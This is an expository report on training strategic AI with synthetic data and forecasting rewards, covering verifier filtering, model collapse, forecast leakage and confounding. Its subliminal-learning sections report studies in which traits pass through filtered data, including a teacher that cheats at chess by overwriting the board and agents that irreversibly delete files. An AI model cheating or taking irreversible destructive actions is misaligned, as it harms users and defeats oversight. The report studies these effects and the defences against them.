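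Keeping the original data is therefore sensible, but the bicycle firm has only 30 recorded entries. With ten relevant features, the formula gives a first error of 0.53σ², compared with 0.003σ² for 3,000 entries. Accumulating data would keep the firm's error below 0.87σ², which is still poor. The records may also contain no ruined firm, as in the earlier price-war example.

### How good does the filter have to be?

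Most developers use a verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, to discard bad examples before training on a model's output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show why this can help. They trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, a mathematical task with checkable answers, and found that it could produce good answers without being able to identify them. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 best candidates was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the one it gave the highest confidence was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

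Their theory covers yes-or-no labels, unlimited data and a single round of retraining. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds if correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering, so that (1 − p)φ > pψ. The largest error rate that the verifier can handle is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%. If a verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong examples, the limit equals its accuracy. A verifier that is right 60% of the time can therefore handle data that is up to 60% wrong, while one that is right 25% of the time lowers the limit to 25%, which is worse than using no filter. A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. When the researchers retrained on summaries by Llama 2, selecting them with Llama 2 itself gave better results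 than selecting them with the newer Llama 3.

Verification can thus prevent collapse even when the verifier makes many mistakes, but systematic mistakes become more serious over repeated rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with a verifier that accepts examples consistent with its imperfect knowledge. Filtering can improve the model at first because it removes noise, but in the long run the model converges to the centre of the verifier's knowledge. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model that started from 500 real images improved over 40 filtered rounds, while one without a filter deteriorated badly.

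If the same holds for market simulators, which Yi and colleagues did not test, a biased verifier could make an accurate simulator worse. Suppose the true yearly risk of ruin from undercutting is 10%, but the verifier accepts episodes as if it were 4%. A simulator that starts at 2% would improve until it reaches 4%. One that starts at 9% correctly shows undercutting to be a bad choice, but it would also move towards 4% and end up showing it to be a good one. In both cases, the developer would see the verifier accept a growing share of the simulator's episodes.

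### Fewer strategies and recycled scenarios

Filtering by score can remove variety even if every score is accurate. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeated selection by reward concentrates a model on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose, for example, that the bicycle firm's policy proposes selling through a distributor half the time and a trial in one city the other half. The evaluator scores the distributor plan 0.80 and the trial 0.79. Each round, the policy writes two plans per scenario, the evaluator keeps the higher-scoring one, and the next policy imitates the plans that were kept. The distributor's share rises from 50% to 75%, then 94%, then 99.6%. Three rounds have almost eliminated a sound strategy because of a 0.01 difference in score, which could easily be an error.

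Scenarios can be repetitive even when the wording varies. Simia's 30,000 office trajectories, for example, came from only 76 seeds. If N trajectories come in groups of m that share a seed, and any two in a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trajectories would be worth about 740 independent ones, and generating millions more from the same seeds could not raise this above 760. The correlation is assumed rather than measured from Simia's data, and the survey by Li and colleagues describes the evaluation of environments' diversity as under-researched. The calculation still shows why a developer should count the distinct situations behind a dataset as well as its trajectories. In the bicycle firm example, a model trained on a thousand versions of one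 timid rival would learn little about aggressive rivals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up habits that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, break the experiment into four steps:

1. A prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
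2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. The student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

One explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes all its outputs, including the numbers. If the student started from the same weights, the easiest way to reproduce those numbers may be to make the same internal change, which also gives it the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the signal depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that hiding these positions during training mostly removes the effect.

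The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many more combinations of small models and found some transfer. They measured how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. By chance, this share would rarely exceed 5%.

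| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can occur between a teacher and student with different base models, but it is usually weak. Having different base models no longer protects the student if it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of the words the teacher chose. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model did not consistently strengthen transfer. The probabilities also contain more direct clues, since they cover animal names that never appear in the text.

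The effect also depends on how the model is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a frozen model. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. When they removed the system prompt that had accompanied the numbers in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. They found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights, but Tang and colleagues found one when they did so in a much smaller model.

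Training on number sequences can also transfer more complex behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) modified a teacher model so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities over possible tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

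### Hidden habits in agent trajectories

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested trajectories similar to those a strategic pipeline would use. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans from 60 prompts for harmless tasks, such as producing a report. A filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. Student models trained on the remaining plans then faced ambiguous tasks that allowed either archiving or deleting, such as handling a suspicious file.

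In the first test, the student only wrote a plan. In the second, it could investigate, and its actions took effect.

| Student's teacher | Deletes first, plan only | Episodes ending in irreversible deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

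The second and third rows show that some of the increase in the first test came from students learning to act immediately, whatever the teacher's preference. That part mostly disappeared when students could investigate, but the preference for deletion remained. The results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test, so a developer who trained only one student might miss the problem.

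A language model that checked the filtered plans found only one bad plan in 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the transfer. But the plans had narrowed in ways that can't be seen by checking them one at a time. They averaged 9 to 14 words and about one tool call, compared with 65 words and 3.5 calls for the original model. The filter had also discarded 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, and left examples for only 22 to 52 of the 60 prompts. Dang and colleagues suspect that the pattern of missing prompts may carry the teacher's preference, but they could not establish how the preference is transferred.

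None of these experiments tested a strategic trait such as readiness to escalate, so applying the result to strategy is an inference. Such a trait would most likely spread through a pipeline that uses one base model in several roles. If the bicycle firm trains one copy to play an aggressive rival and later uses that copy to write routine sales reports for the policy's training, the policy could become more aggressive even though the reports contain no price wars. Using a model from another family to write the reports would reduce this risk, as long as the policy trains on the text and not on the other model's probabilities. It would not prevent ordinary imitation, so a policy trained on a cautious teacher's market-entry plans would still learn to be cautious.

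Developers may be able to detect hidden traits directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares how a model's weights change across several fine-tuning tasks to find an inherited trait without knowing what it is. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds a training constraint that suppresses the transfer of traits while preserving performance on the task. More simply, the bicycle firm can test the finished policy in situations where both an aggressive and a patient response are reasonable, and compare its choices with the starting model's.

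## Forecasting: training on outcomes that do arrive

The answer to a forecasting question, such as whether a rival will cut its prices by March, is known once the date arrives. Language models can write thousands of these questions and later events settle them, whereas no panel of officers could supply such answers for a war plan. The policy answers each question with a probability, and its reward depends on what happened.

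### Why honesty pays

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − y)²

Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For an event with a 70% chance, these are the average costs of two forecasts:

- Forecasting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
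- Forecasting 1.0 costs 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

If an event's true chance is q and a model forecasts p, the model's average squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is due to luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so a model minimizes its expected error by reporting the probability it believes. Rewarding correct yes-or-no answers doesn't encourage this honesty, because a model gets the same reward whether it was 51% or 99% sure.

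GRPO can undermine this incentive when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a model forecasts 0.7 for events that happen 70% of the time, then without this division, each event that happens pushes the forecast up in proportion to the remaining gap of 0.3, and each one that doesn't happen pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. The pushes balance on average (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7). Dividing by the standard deviation makes all pushes about equally large, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the forecast drifts towards certainty.

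In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for questions with several possible answers, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme, though the model's top answer was right about as often as before. They therefore subtract the group's average without dividing, as SocioHack's developers did.

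### OpenForecaster: 52,183 questions from the news

A news article reports what happened, so a language model can turn it into a question whose answer is already known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on such questions. DeepSeek-v3 wrote up to three questions per article, each with background and rules for deciding the answer. One question was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Llama-4-Maverick then checked and edited the questions.

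| Stage | Questions left |
| --- | --- |
| Written from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| About the future, with one clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types removed, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the questions chosen in the third row contained their own answer, although the prompt had forbidden this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected most of them, and a text search caught the rest. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, while training on 30,000 questions without leaked answers improved them. Training on just 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them even more.

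The questions are open-ended because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right with bad reasoning. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model reports c as its confidence, it scores c² on average, which is only 0.01 for a 10% guess. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added 1 point for a correct answer, which raises the average score for the 10% guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4%.

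On 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not used in training, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model 15 times its size. Several large models gave the right answer more often than OpenForecaster, however, and GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

The body of the paper also reports that training made long-term forecasts 44% more consistent on one measure and 19% on another, but the table in its appendix gives 15% and 4%. The trained model did worse on one check, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

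### How answers leak

Any system that trains on past events has to hide what came later. Many researchers rely on a search engine's date filter to do this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

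On 93 questions with such leaks, a model scored 0.242 when given only clean pages and 0.108 when given the leaky ones. A developer could easily mistake that gap for forecasting skill. RL would also reward the policy for finding leaks.

The order of search results can leak information about later events even if the pages themselves don't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search restricted to 2022 still uses today's ranking algorithm, which may favour pages that later events made important. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and excluded articles from the last month before the answer was known.

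Better filters still miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If leaks occur independently, an agent that reads 50 results has about an even chance of seeing at least one leak.

Leaks can also come from what the model has already learned. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore events after a certain date doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify which of its knowledge is too recent. The safest approach is to use only events from after the model's release. OpenForecaster's test questions meet this standard, but its training questions run from January 2024 to April 2025, when Qwen3, the model it started from, was released. Qwen3's training data may therefore cover some of those events.

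### Waiting for the answer

The answers to questions about the future can't leak, because nobody has them yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on such questions. Every day the system collects about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 20:00, the policy searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the system stores the trajectories. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the policy.

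The system discards questions it can't find an answer to on time, which were an average of 35.65% of the questions over five days of observation. At that rate, eight days of training would yield about 2,600 usable answers, a twentieth of OpenForecaster's dataset. Charts in the paper show better accuracy and Brier scores for all three small models tested. But the models could look up betting odds during their searches, so some of the improvement may come from learning to copy those odds.

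The larger problem with waiting is that it's only practical for questions that resolve quickly, such as FutureWorld's question about whether the next day's high in Dallas will be 84 to 85°F. The bicycle firm wants to know what its rival will do over three years, and by the time that outcome arrived, the system would be training a policy several generations out of date. Past events can supply three-year questions immediately, but only if the model's training data predates the answers.

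### Two results from October 2026

AlphaBet, the system by Ye and colleagues, trains the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 past events from the betting market Polymarket. It gets more feedback from each event by having the model forecast it on about four different dates, searching only the news available by then. Each forecast is scored against the final outcome. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2.

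| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The extra dates helped early forecasts most. They improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the answer was known, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. They don't reduce the effect of luck as much as 3,965 separate events would, because all forecasts for one event share the same outcome.

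Ye and colleagues also tested how much of AlphaBet's improvement came from better research and how much from better judgement. They gave the articles found by the untrained model and by AlphaBet to several models, which made forecasts without searching. These models scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles than with the untrained model's. When AlphaBet and the untrained model forecast from the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better. Training had therefore mostly improved how AlphaBet turned evidence into probabilities.

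*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, using a three-layer filter against leaks. On 265 new questions, the model scored 0.254 (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The paper presents this as beating frontier performance, but a gap of 0.002 on so few questions could easily be luck.

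Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. The market price did better, at about 0.189. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out those that were nearly settled, judging by the market price. Training made the model's stated confidence more realistic and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly all. But showing a model the market price improved its score by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as any training the researchers tried.

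### Luck, and a rubric that ignores the outcome

In one published run, the trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The leak filter blocked two pages, and the model relied on results about the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and the 2024 election campaign. It gave a probability of 20% and the answer was no, so it earned an excellent score of 0.04 with evidence that was nearly two years old.

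Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecast's Brier score is only 0.01 better on average, and it is worse whenever the event doesn't happen. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. RL can average out luck over tens of thousands of questions, but there aren't that many strategic decisions to train on.

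Developers can also reward a policy for matching the market price before the outcome is known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says this reduces variance but adds bias. If an event has a 70% chance and the market price is 65%, the price is a much steadier target than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a policy trained on it learns a forecast that is 5 points too low. The survey also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome.

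*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) proposed rewarding the quality of the model's research instead. The team had examined 150 runs by leading models and found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. In their method, the policy regularly condenses its findings into a short summary, and a language model grades each stretch of work without knowing the outcome. The rubric covers the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and the summary's accuracy. Invented facts and other serious violations earn −1.

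Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way, then tested it on real outcomes:

| Forecaster (Brier score) | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After imitation only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

Learned evaluators are rarely tested this way. The rubric training didn't use the outcomes, so better forecasts afterwards suggest that the grader was rewarding something useful. The planner GIPFEL-I was never given such a test. However, the Polymarket questions came from a single week, and the main experiments didn't include the same model trained on outcomes. The rubric also isn't enough by itself, since PPO with the rubric but without the summaries made the original model slightly worse on Polymarket.

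### A good forecast can recommend the wrong action

The bicycle firm needs a forecast for each plan to choose between building a factory and selling through a distributor. It will carry out only one plan, so only one forecast can be scored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) draws this distinction between conditions that can occur and counterfactual ones, whose results nobody can observe.

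Records of other firms seem to solve the problem, since some built factories and others used distributors. But those firms had reasons for their choices. Suppose managers could tell whether a market was growing and usually built factories only if it was, while the records don't include this information. These are the results of 200 invented market entries:

| Market | Factory succeeded | Distributor succeeded |
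| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Stagnant | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 62 of 100 (62%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

A forecaster trained on these records will correctly learn that 62% of factories and 56% of distributor deals succeed. The firm will therefore build a factory, although a distributor is the better choice in both kinds of market. If its market is equally likely to be growing or stagnant, the chances of success are 50% for a factory and 65% for a distributor. The choice is *confounded* because market growth affected both which option firms chose and how often they succeeded.

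The Brier score makes this worse because, on such records, a forecaster who gave the useful answers, 50% and 65%, would score worse than one who answered 62% and 56%. RL on that score would therefore train a model to give the misleading numbers, and more records of the same kind would only bring its answers closer to them.

Economists and bloggers have argued over the same problem in *futarchy*, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose public policies by betting on their results. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a society using futarchy makes the wrong decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares the problem to studying vitamin D, because people who take it have lower death rates but are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Hanson agrees in *Decision Selection Bias* that a market's estimate can differ from what a decision would cause, but argues in *Futarchy's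 Minor Flaw* that making some decisions at random solves the problem. If the choice between factory and distributor had been made by coin flip in every market, the records would show 50% and 65%. The firm could set prices at random in different cities, but no government would make decisions about a nuclear threat that way.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, showed that trained forecasters make this mistake. He tested four models that predict numbers over time, such as sales, and let users enter a planned action, such as a price schedule. In artificial data where the action's effect was known, a hidden cause influenced both the action and the result. All four models attributed part of the hidden cause's influence to the action, and three overstated the action's effect more than an ordinary regression did. A regression given the hidden cause's future values found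 the true effect, but giving the models those values removed less than half of the error in one and little or none in the others.

Further training on 3,000 synthetic series that included interventions cut the error by 52% to 61% and made ordinary forecasts only 1% to 3% less accurate. A simulator can supply this kind of data because it can run both the chosen option and the rejected one, though the data will include the simulator's errors. Bai's models don't read text, so whether the same training would help a language model choose a strategy is untested.

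### Testing simulators and evaluators with forecasts

Developers can also use forecasts to check the other parts of a synthetic pipeline. Mi and colleagues compared their economic simulator's predictions for 2024 with the actual figures, and Chai and colleagues tested what a model had learned from their grader against real outcomes. Developers of a strategic simulator could run a similar test. Before the bicycle firm cuts its price, they would run the simulator 1,000 times and record how often the simulated rival responds within three months. That share is a forecast, and after three months they can calculate its Brier score.

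Such a test would reveal large errors in common events fairly quickly. If the rival responds to a price cut in 10% of simulated runs but 40% of the time in reality, it would take about 43 price cuts for the expected gap in Brier score between the simulator and a correct forecast to reach twice its standard error. The earlier price-war simulator put the yearly risk of ruin at 2% instead of 10%. Detecting that error by the same standard would take about 225 firm-years of undercutting.

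An evaluator could score real companies' published plans before the results are known. But if higher-scoring plans then did better, the scores might only reflect how well-run the companies were, since a well-run company would succeed with almost any plan. A fairer test would be to score several plans that the bicycle firm considers acceptable, assign them to cities at random and compare the scores with the sales.
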